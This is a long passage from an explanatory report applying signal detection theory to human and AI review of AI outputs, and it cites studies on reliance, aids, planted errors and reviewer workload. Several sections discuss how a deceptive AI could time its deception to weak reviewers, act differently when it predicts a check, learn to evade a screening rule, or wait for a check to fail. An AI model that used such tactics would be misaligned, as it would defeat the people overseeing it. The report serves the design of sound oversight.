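Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested something closer to unannounced deception. People answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. For the first four discussions, the researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for a wrong one. Participants were told in the consent form that the study involved some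 deception, but not what it was.

When people learned after each discussion whether their final answer was right, they came to rely on the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so without feedback they did not become more wary even after several conversations with an assistant that was always wrong.

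People found the questions hard and couldn't look up the answers, so the result doesn't extend to reviewers who can check them. But it suggests that experience with a deceptive system won't by itself make reviewers suspicious.

### A deceiver that responds to the reviewer

Detection theory assumes that the base rate and the difficulty of the cases don't depend on who is reviewing them. Hiring a better radiologist, for example, doesn't make tumours rarer. But a deceiver that takes the reviewer into account can change how often it deceives and how hard the deception is to catch.

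Suppose a deceiver gains G if a false output gets through and loses L if the reviewer catches it. Deceiving pays, on average, when (1 − H) × G exceeds H × L, that is, when

H < G/(G + L)

If G and L are equal, deception is worthwhile against a reviewer who catches 40% of it but not against one who catches 60%. The better reviewer may then see no deception at all, but that would be a result of her checking, not a reason to check less. If her employer concluded that the system was honest and cut back on checking, deception would become worthwhile again.

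An AI system needn't make this calculation explicitly, and it couldn't do so accurately without knowing the hit rate. Bond and DePaulo apply the same logic to people, arguing that liars who can choose where to lie should prefer trusting listeners. They suggest that liars and listeners may have reached an equilibrium. If listeners were much better at catching lies, people would attempt few of them, and if liars were much better at lying, fewer people would tell the truth.

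Difficulty changes in a similar way. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of false figures and 20% of misleading omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, her hit rate is 50%. If honest errors are also split equally, she will catch about half of them at work. If a deceiver uses only omissions, she will catch 20%. An average hit rate can therefore greatly overstate protection against deception, and the lowest rate among the types of problem is a safer guide. Even that covers only the types that the tester thought of. (Searching for flaws that nobody has thought of is the subject of the section on red teaming.)

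Checking a sample of outputs also provides weaker evidence when a system may be deceptive. The 352 sound drafts in the previous section are evidence of a low error rate only if the unchecked drafts resemble the checked ones. If a system behaves differently when it predicts a check, the sample shows only that behavior.

A milder form of this problem arises without deception. When a developer trains a system on its reviewers' decisions, the errors they catch become rarer, so the kinds they miss make up a growing share of those that remain. Beth's hit rate on last year's outputs then overstates her hit rate on this year's, even if she has improved a little. Her employer would have to remeasure it after each round of training, using fresh outputs and an answer key that doesn't depend on what reviewers approved.

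## How AI advice and automated checks change the reviewer

Many reviewers have an aid, such as a program, often itself an AI, that recommends a decision, explains its recommendation or flags passages that look wrong. An aid gives the reviewer a second source of evidence, so the two together can have a higher d' than either alone. It can also shift the reviewer's criterion and, over time, change how well the reviewer works without it.

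### One criterion for flagged outputs, another for the rest

Suppose 10% of outputs contain an error, and an aid with a d' of 2 flags 84% of the bad outputs and 16% of the sound ones. Then 37% of the flagged outputs are bad, compared with 2% of the unflagged ones. Because these base rates differ, each group has its own best criterion, and the reviewer should need less evidence to reject a flagged output than an unflagged one.

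Let h be the share of bad outputs that the aid flags and f the share of sound ones. As before, p is the base rate, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should reject an output when the likelihood ratio of their own evidence exceeds

β*(flag) = (1 − p)/p × A/M × f/h

β*(no flag) = (1 − p)/p × A/M × (1 − f)/(1 − h)

Taking the logarithm of each and dividing by the reviewer's d' gives two criteria. The distance between them is

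gap = ln[h(1 − f) / (f(1 − h))] / d'

The base rate and the costs cancel out. The gap is wide when the aid is good and narrow when the reviewer is good.

Beth, the hypothetical reviewer, has a d' of 1.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, her best criterion without the aid is 0. With the aid, her best criterion is −1.1 for outputs the aid flags and 1.1 for the rest.

| How Beth uses the flag | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | d' |
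|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 77% | 23% | 1.5 |
| Moves her criterion half as far as she should | 85% | 15% | 2.1 |
| Uses the best two criteria | 87% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Always follows it | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |

A yes-or-no flag omits the strength of the aid's evidence. If Beth saw a graded score instead and correctly combined it with her own evidence, she and the aid would have a joint d' of √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5.

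Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A reviewer who relies too much on flags makes both mistakes, too readily approving unflagged outputs and rejecting flagged ones. Her overall criterion can still look normal, so a tester should calculate the criterion (c) separately for flagged and unflagged outputs.

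### Underusing a good aid

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an aid's verdict. Forty percent of the items were defective. Each student worked with a weak aid (d' of 1.0) and a strong one (2.3). For half of the students, the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped more, so these students had a d' of about 1.0 on their own, while the other half had about 2.3.

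| Student's own d' | Aid's d' | Gap between criteria: best → actual | Joint d': best → actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 → 2.0 | 2.3 → 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 → 0.7 | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 3.0 → 2.6 |

Students with poor discrimination and a strong aid moved their criterion only about half as far as they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability, even though they learned after every item whether they had been right.

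The researchers also measured the student's contribution to each decision as the share of uncertainty about the student's choice that remained once the aid's verdict was known. For a student with a d' of 1.0 and the strong aid, the best share was 12%, but the actual share was 46%. This is awkward for rules that require human oversight, because a user who contributes a lot to the decisions can make them worse when the aid is much better than the user.

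The aid's criterion for flagging items also matters. In a second experiment, one aid with a d' of 2.3 flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. A red light raised the chance of a defect only from 40% to 51%, while a green light meant the item was almost certainly intact. If a developer sets an AI checker to flag anything faintly suspicious, reviewers will similarly learn little from its flags, although they can rely on a missing flag.

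### Errors that the aid and the reviewer share

The calculations for Beth assume that she and the aid make their mistakes independently. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that this isn't always so, for example when the person and a second AI both check an output against the same faulty source. If r is the correlation between the reviewer's suspicion and the aid's, among sound outputs and among bad ones, the best joint sensitivity is given by

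d'² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²)

d₁ and d₂ are their separate sensitivities. For Beth and a graded aid with a d' of 2, the joint d' falls from 2.5 when r is 0 to 2.1 when r is 0.5. When r is 0.75, the joint d' is 2.0, the same as the aid's alone, so Beth adds nothing.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found signs of shared errors in ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared two ways of using an AI. In one, a person saw the AI's advice before deciding. In the other, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person decided without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated the second method by pairing people who had judged the same cases unaided.

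| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person with advice was right | Independent second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person agreed with the AI's mistake slightly more than half the time, without knowing the AI's answer. Cases that misled the AI evidently tended to mislead people too.

People who saw the advice could hardly tell wrong advice from correct advice, and they rejected most of both. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 66% of the correct advice, which gives a d' of 0.4 and a c of −0.6 if wrong advice is treated as the signal.

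The independent arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The averages imply that the second person and the AI were each right in about 62% of disputed cases. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from overruling the AI less often, rather than from better judgment about when to overrule it.

These people often stuck to their own first answers. People who see the advice before forming a view can make the opposite mistake and accept it too readily. Wrong advice also influences them more when they are short of time, as the puzzle experiments described earlier showed.

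### Recommendations that lower the evidence people require

An aid can also change a person's criterion without affecting accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme connected some of the words. In some cases it did not. One group had no help, and the other four each used a different design of AI aid, all of them 70% accurate. Participants judged ten sets with feedback and ten without.

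Accuracy was similar across the five groups, and sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly. The groups did differ significantly in their criterion, which here means how much evidence people needed before accepting that a theme was present.

| Aid | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
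| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The recommendations made people more willing to accept themes. Accepting a theme is like approving an AI's claim, so the sign of the change in c flips when the signal is an error, and the shift counts as a higher c in this report. For someone with a d' of 1, the largest shift would raise the share of real themes accepted from about 25% to 37%, and the share of impostors accepted from about 5% to 9%.

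This shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", isn't necessarily harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, with a criterion of about 1.2. If half the themes were real, and accepting a false theme was as bad as rejecting a real one, the recommendations moved people closer to the best criterion. The same shift would do harm if accepting a false claim were much worse than rejecting a true one, as in Benk and Miller's example of an analyst identifying a criminal suspect.

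People took an average of 28.9 seconds per set with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with only the exploration tools. Every group's d' rose between the first and second halves of the session, and it rose most in the group with only the tools.

Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d' but not a different criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. The data don't establish this, because the participants were lay people with differing task knowledge, not professionals. Also, finding no link between knowledge and the criterion doesn't show that a recommendation moves everyone's criterion equally. Testing that would require comparing the size of the shift between people with high and low task knowledge.

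### Screen design and warnings

An employer can also change what reviewers see on the screen or what they hear beforehand. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, asked participants, mostly students, to imagine working in a personnel department and to check details that an AI had extracted from CVs. They analysed data from 187 people and varied how accurate the AI was, whether the screen showed where each detail came from, and how much information appeared at once. They expected mistakes to be harder to catch when the AI was more accurate. The design significantly affected how well people checked the AI's work.

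*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, reports two online experiments. One varied the information people received before they started checking, and the other varied how the screen presented information during the task. Both changes significantly affected error detection.

Telling reviewers beforehand to be sceptical is an obvious precaution. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested it at Paderborn University in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted geometric shapes by hidden rules, or photographs into real and AI-generated. They did this first alone and then with simulated AI advice, at least a day later in the laboratory experiments. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 45%, then returned to 90%. Everyone was told that the AI was good but could err, and half were also told to stay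 cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

Advice raised the average d' by 0.85 with the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 without it. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and according to the discussion there was no change, with a slight tendency to worsen. The instruction helped in one of the four experiments. The results are clearer when the trials are split by whether the advice was right.

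| Change in d' compared with working alone | Sceptical instruction | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was correct | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

The instruction made people benefit slightly less from good advice and gave them little or no protection from bad advice. General suspicion would have this effect if people couldn't tell which advice to doubt.

Participants noticed when the advice got much worse. They reported less trust and more distrust, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. But their use of the advice recovered, and their d' was about 2.0 both before and after the bad period. An employer who relies on trust surveys could therefore misjudge how much reviewers use an aid.

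Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to chatbot notices that warn of possible mistakes. They cite another experiment in which a warning did reduce over-reliance, and suggest it may have worked because it stayed on screen throughout.

### People overruling an accurate lie detector

People detect lies poorly, as a previous section described, so an accurate lie detector should help them a great deal. Loconte and colleagues tested this in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They gave 373 people short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictional AI. Participants then judged each account on the same scale as the AI, from certainly a lie to certainly true. The AI was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others.

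| | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people guided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Under the bell-curve model, the drop from 0.90 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in d' from 1.8 to 1.0. People could have kept the whole advantage by copying the AI's answers. With the inaccurate AI, the difference was not statistically significant.

People disagreed with the AI mainly when it accused someone of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate AI's "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "true", but moved its "true" verdicts only 3 points towards "lie". Across both AIs, people moved further from an accusation when the AI was more confident in it. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because a confident verdict is near the end of the scale, which leaves more room to move away from it. But people made larger changes to more confident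 verdicts only when those verdicts were accusations, which chance alone wouldn't explain.

Reluctance to call someone a liar can't by itself explain the fall in AUC. If everyone had moved every verdict the same distance towards "true", the ranking of the statements, and therefore the AUC, would have stayed the same. People must have changed some verdicts much more than others, and often the wrong ones. Differences in how people used the scale may account for some of the fall, since the analysis pooled everyone's answers.

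Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies changed its verdicts more. The researchers also suggest that people wanted a stronger justification before accusing someone because a false accusation has social consequences. Participants' answers had no consequences in the experiment, so people may behave differently when they are rewarded for being right. In an earlier study the researchers cite, people who chose to consult a lie detector were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw its verdicts automatically.

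### AI overseers have criteria too

When the aid is a second AI that checks the first, the checker's criterion can also shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one. Some recommendations came with a trace, a written account of the steps the recommending AI had supposedly taken. The most elaborate traces included a claim that the AI had rechecked the requirement at issue, which was false when the recommendation was wrong.

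One might expect such a trace to make the overseers gullible. Instead, it made some of them more suspicious.

| | Bad recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Most elaborate trace | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

The shift came almost entirely from three open-weight models. One went from rejecting 58% of sound recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed little. Many false alarms occurred because the overseer could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling the reviews fixed this and reduced false alarms, but the three open-weight models still produced more of them as the traces became more elaborate.

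The overseers caught nearly every error, but they always had the review that exposed it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a trace would hide a subtler mistake. Also, no people judged the same cases.

The shift changes how likely a flagged output is to be bad, which matters to a human who works from such an overseer's flags. If 10% of outputs are bad, the rates in the table imply that 22% of flagged outputs are bad when there is no trace and 16% when there is the elaborate one. A reviewer who had learned the right criterion for flagged outputs would need a new one, even though only the first AI's description of its work had changed.

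### When the aid stops working

The experiments so far measured people over one or two sessions. Over months, an automated check can also remove the practice that keeps reviewers skilled. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much skill to maintain in case its check fails. In their model, independent sources of evidence add up as

d'² = baseline + K + d'²(check)

The baseline is what people can detect without special training, and K is the skill that training and practice add. The table illustrates the model with simulated results, not measurements of any real organisation, and the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%.

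| d' of the check | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best check, d'² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16, so d' is 4.1 and the organisation catches 99.3% of errors. When the check fails, d'² falls to 0.73, so d' is 0.85 and the organisation catches 21.5% of errors.

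The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and knows that skills fade, but extra skill adds little while the check is so good. Raising K by 2 would increase the share of errors caught from 99.3% to 99.6% while the check works, and from 21.5% to 50% when it first fails. If failures are rare enough, the extra skill costs more than it saves.

Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best check still misses fewer errors on average than the one with the weakest (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but it misses more during failures (41% compared with 23%). The average would be misleading if errors clustered during failures, for example because a software update disabled the check and introduced bugs at the same time. A deceptive system that could wait for the check to fail would also be able to act when the organisation was least likely to catch it.

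Training that starts after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If a share q of skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to have an effect, an organisation that needs a skill level K* throughout must start with

K = K* / q^(L − 1)

If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods, they need 37% more skill than the minimum when the automated check fails. They can also flag outputs on weaker evidence until the check is working again. In the simulation, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound outputs instead of 5% raises the share of errors caught at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

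The result depends on skill fading without practice and on the check substituting for skill. An organisation could avoid most of the decline by replacing the lost practice with good training. Some tools may also make expert judgement more valuable.

The closest real evidence that Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

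Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so that share is not a hit rate. If the same proportion had them in both periods, the hit rate fell by about a fifth. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between periods, or the doctors may have searched less carefully without losing any skill. The result fits the idea that routine use of AI weakens unaided detection, but the study can't establish the cause.

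Evidence from aviation is also indirect. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well the pilots flew a manual approach.

A proposed direct test of the mechanism would give teams a checking tool in random order and regularly test every team without it. Some teams, chosen by a separate random draw, would also get extra training, to find out whether it prevents a decline in performance without the tool.

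## Organising review: who checks, for how long, and how it is tested

An AI system can produce outputs faster than people can read them, so whoever organises review has to ration reviewers' time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

How thoroughly a team can review AI outputs depends on how many need review in a given period, how long each review takes and how much reviewer time is available. A team with 600 minutes for 300 outputs has 2 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, the team can check 60 outputs and leave 240 unread, or skim all 300.

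Reviewers who skim tend to approve more. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

Reviewers may also dislike having to check everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or checking borderline grades. The study used workshops to collect participants' experiences, so it doesn't show which approach catches the most errors.

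Hiring reviewers raises C, but the workload may grow faster. If the workload V × L grows by a share g each year and C stays the same, the team runs out of time after

ln(C / (V × L)) / ln(1 + g) years

If submissions grow 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives 2.6 more years before the work exceeds their capacity. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before that point. Naito therefore wants patent offices, courts and journals, which must accept work from anyone, to limit how much they take in. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Naito's growth rates are assumptions, and other institutions may face slower growth. A company that reviews its own AI can limit volume more easily because it decides how many outputs to generate.

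### Three ways to spend 600 minutes

Suppose 15 of the 300 outputs are bad, reviewers reject 10% of the sound outputs they read, and outputs that nobody reads are released. Reviewers' d' is 1 after 2 minutes with an output and 2.5 after 10 minutes, roughly matching the levelling-off curve in the section on time limits. Since z(0.10) is −1.28, the hit rate H satisfies z(H) = d' − 1.28, so reviewers catch 39% of the bad outputs they read for 2 minutes and 89% of those they read for 10.

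| Plan | Bad outputs read | Bad outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 300 for 2 minutes | 15 | 5.8 | 28.5 |
| Read a random 60 for 10 minutes | 3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Read 60 chosen by a screen for 10 minutes | 10.5 | 9.3 | 5.0 |

The screen in the third plan can be any method that picks out risky outputs with little effort, such as an automatic checker, the AI's own confidence score or a rule like "every letter that mentions a dose". In this example, the 60 outputs it selects include 70% of the bad ones.

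The ranking depends on the reviewers' d' and the quality of the screen, but not on how common errors are, since doubling the number of bad outputs would double the number caught in all three cases.

| Changed assumption | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|
| Read all: d' after 2 minutes is 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Read all: d' after 2 minutes is 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Screen: captures 20% of errors, no better than chance | 2.7 |
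| Screen: captures 44% of errors | 5.9 |
| Screen: d' on the selected outputs is only 1.5 | 6.2 |

If most errors are visible at a glance, reading everything quickly is almost as good as using the screen. The screen has to capture at least 44% of the errors to beat a quick read of everything. Reviewers' d' could be lower on the selected outputs than on a random sample, because the correct outputs that the screen selects tend to look odd. Even with a d' of 1.5, reviewers would catch slightly more errors using the screen than by reading everything quickly.

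No reviewer, however skilled, can catch the 4.5 bad outputs that the screen leaves out. A deceptive system that learned how the screen selects outputs could make that number much larger. To watch for this, the team can read 10 of the 240 outputs that the screen passed over in each batch, which will turn up an error about once in six batches. This is slow, but without it the team would learn about the screen's misses only from complaints.

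Random sampling catches the fewest errors, but it measures how common errors are. If the team finds 3 bad outputs in a random sample of 60, the error rate is probably between 2% and 14%. One error may also reveal a cause that helps the team find others. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on oversight, warns that sampling often happens after decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

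If each rejection takes 10 minutes to handle, reading all 300 outputs adds 343 minutes of work, compared with 143 for the screened plan. A team with 600 minutes in total would not have time for either plan.

### Setting the cut-off from costs

The same 10% false-alarm rate made the three plans easy to compare, but it isn't necessarily the right rate for any of them. The best-criterion formula from the section on error frequency sets the cut-off from the base rate and the cost of each mistake. An equivalent rule is easier to explain to reviewers. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, they should reject an output when the chance that it is bad exceeds

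A / (A + M)

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

To set M and A, a manager can ask whoever would bear the consequences how many sound outputs they would delay to stop one bad one. The manager can then compare possible cut-offs on a test set. The table illustrates this comparison with Amir and Beth, the invented reviewers who both have a d' of 1.5. It shows the weighted total of errors per 1,000 outputs, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

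| | 5% of outputs bad | 1% of outputs bad |
|---|---|---|
| Amir's cut-off (catches 50%, rejects 7% of sound outputs) | 567 | 169 |
| Beth's cut-off (catches 84%, rejects 31% of sound outputs) | 455 | 339 |
| Approve everything | 1,000 | 200 |

At a 5% error rate, Beth's cut-off is cheaper. At 1%, it costs more than no review, although she still catches 84% of errors. An organisation that switches to a more reliable model should therefore repeat the calculation.

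Reviewers won't use the chosen cut-off if their employer penalises them for it. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number they issued, and many processed them without proper review. In Poland, some managers of job centres discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories. In both cases, pressure from the employer raised the reviewers' cut-off, and training them to spot errors would not have removed that pressure.

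### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of the bad outputs and reject 10% of the sound ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Bad outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reject if either objects | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Reject only if both object | 36% | 1% | 2.0 | 1.3 |

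Under the "either" rule, a bad output gets through only if both people miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the pair catches 84% of bad outputs. A sound output gets through only if both approve it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the pair rejects 19% of sound outputs. Both rates are higher than a single reviewer's 60% and 10%. A single reviewer could also catch 84% by becoming more suspicious, but would then reject 29% of the sound outputs.

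The two rules require very different amounts of work. Under "both must object", which reduces false alarms, the second person reads only the outputs the first rejected, about 38 of the 300 in the example. Under "either objects", which reduces misses, the second person reads the other 262, which is almost as much work as the first review.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each reviewer catches 60% overall. If an error counts as caught when either reviewer flags it, the pair catches 75%, compared with 84% if their mistakes were independent. Pairing people with different expertise should help more than pairing two people with the same training.

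The time a second reviewer would spend could also go to the first. In the screened plan, one person who reads each output for 10 minutes catches 9.3 errors. Two people who each read it for 5 minutes, with cut-offs that keep their joint false-alarm rate at 10%, catch 9.6 if their mistakes are independent. That gain is too small to justify splitting the time. A second reviewer makes more sense once the first has nothing left to check, or when the first might have a reason to approve a bad output.

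The EDPS calls review by two people the "four-eyes principle" and distinguishes a sequential version, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows the other's view. In the forensic study, verifiers disagreed more often when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion, which supports the parallel version. A sequential check can have the same benefit if the screen hides the first decision from the second reviewer.

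One case where EU law requires two reviewers is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* summarises Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring at least two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This is the "either objects" rule, because both people have to agree with the system. It makes sense where a false identification could lead to an arrest.

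### Shifts and roles

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. The limit can't be applied directly to AI review, because a screener sees many bags in 20 minutes, while a reviewer who takes 10 minutes per output would finish two.

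*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. Unassisted work also maintains the reserve of skill described in the previous section, but the organisation has to subtract those hours from C. Breaks alone may not be enough, since people in one face-matching study became worse at spotting impostors over a long session despite regular rests.

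Mitchell and colleagues would also not assign review to anyone who benefits when an output is approved. A salesperson who earns a commission on a contract has a reason to approve it, even if she knows the contract better than anyone else. She could still answer the reviewer's questions.

An organisation can find a suitable session length by putting known errors in the review queue and comparing how many its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

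### Planting errors in the daily queue

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn immediately whether the system had planted one. If it had, they inspect the bag again without the image. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

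The EDPS suggests the same technique, planting errors, to keep people who oversee AI attentive. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and propose that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

#### How many are enough

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her observed hit rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the result doesn't establish that she catches more than half. If she catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60–78%. If planted errors make up 3% of the queue, she has to read more than 3,000 outputs to see 100 of them.

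In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied how many planted threats it takes to tell screeners apart. They analysed nearly 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance.

| Reliability | Planted threats needed per screener, first half-year | Eighth half-year |
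|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for comparing groups and recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual. The number of planted threats needed for a reliable score rose because the average hit rate rose. Once nearly everyone catches over 90% of the planted threats, the scores are too close together to rank people, and replacing the easy images would fix this.

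A formula from test theory predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test. In the first half-year, scores based on 93 threats had a reliability of 0.7. With 20 threats, the reliability would have been about 0.33, meaning that two thirds of the variation between screeners' scores would have been due to chance. The figures will differ for people reviewing AI output, depending on how much their hit rates vary, but a monthly league table based on 20 planted errors is likely to be mostly noise.

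Pass marks have the same problem. Suppose an employer retrains anyone who catches fewer than 14 of 20 canaries. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 80% will fail about 9% of the time, while one with a true hit rate of 60% will pass 25% of the time. A single miss is even weaker evidence, because a reviewer with an 80% hit rate misses one canary in five even when fully alert. Small samples are more useful when the employer combines the results of a whole team.

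#### Counting false alarms and escaped errors

Planted errors measure only the hit rate. Buser and colleagues could not calculate d' because the airport's system gave only total counts of rejected bags, many of which broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Organisations that review AI output can avoid this problem. Somebody usually takes a second look at a rejected output, so the organisation can record how many rejections were unnecessary. If the second look is accurate, the organisation can use these records to calculate the false-alarm rate in ordinary work.

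A team can also use its hit rate to estimate how many real errors it missed. If it catches 70% of planted errors and finds 21 real ones, there were probably about 30 real ones, of which it missed 9. If the 70% comes from catching 14 of 20 planted errors, the number missed could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

#### Making them realistic

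At airports, planted threats seem easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 images containing planted threats. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, after a correction for how the researchers had chosen them. Some threats seemed to pass through other items, and others lay where no terrorist would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found 8% of images unrealistic when the threat was in a bag or suitcase, compared with 65% when it was among loose items in a tray.

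Airports can check this with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found 79% of these items, a lower share than they found of the planted images. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image hit rate. Planted images can therefore help identify stronger and weaker screeners, even when hit rates on them overstate how many real threats screeners catch.

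For AI review, the best source of realistic errors to plant is the organisation's own record of mistakes that customers or colleagues found later. Outputs with planted errors should come through the ordinary queue in the usual format and at unpredictable times. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not which outputs contain them, for the reasons given in the section on blind tests. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the organisation must stop it before it causes harm, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose.

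#### Learning to catch only the planted kind

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors instead of becoming better at finding real ones. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, but screeners kept seeing images from two libraries of about 1,000 each, and the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. So Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

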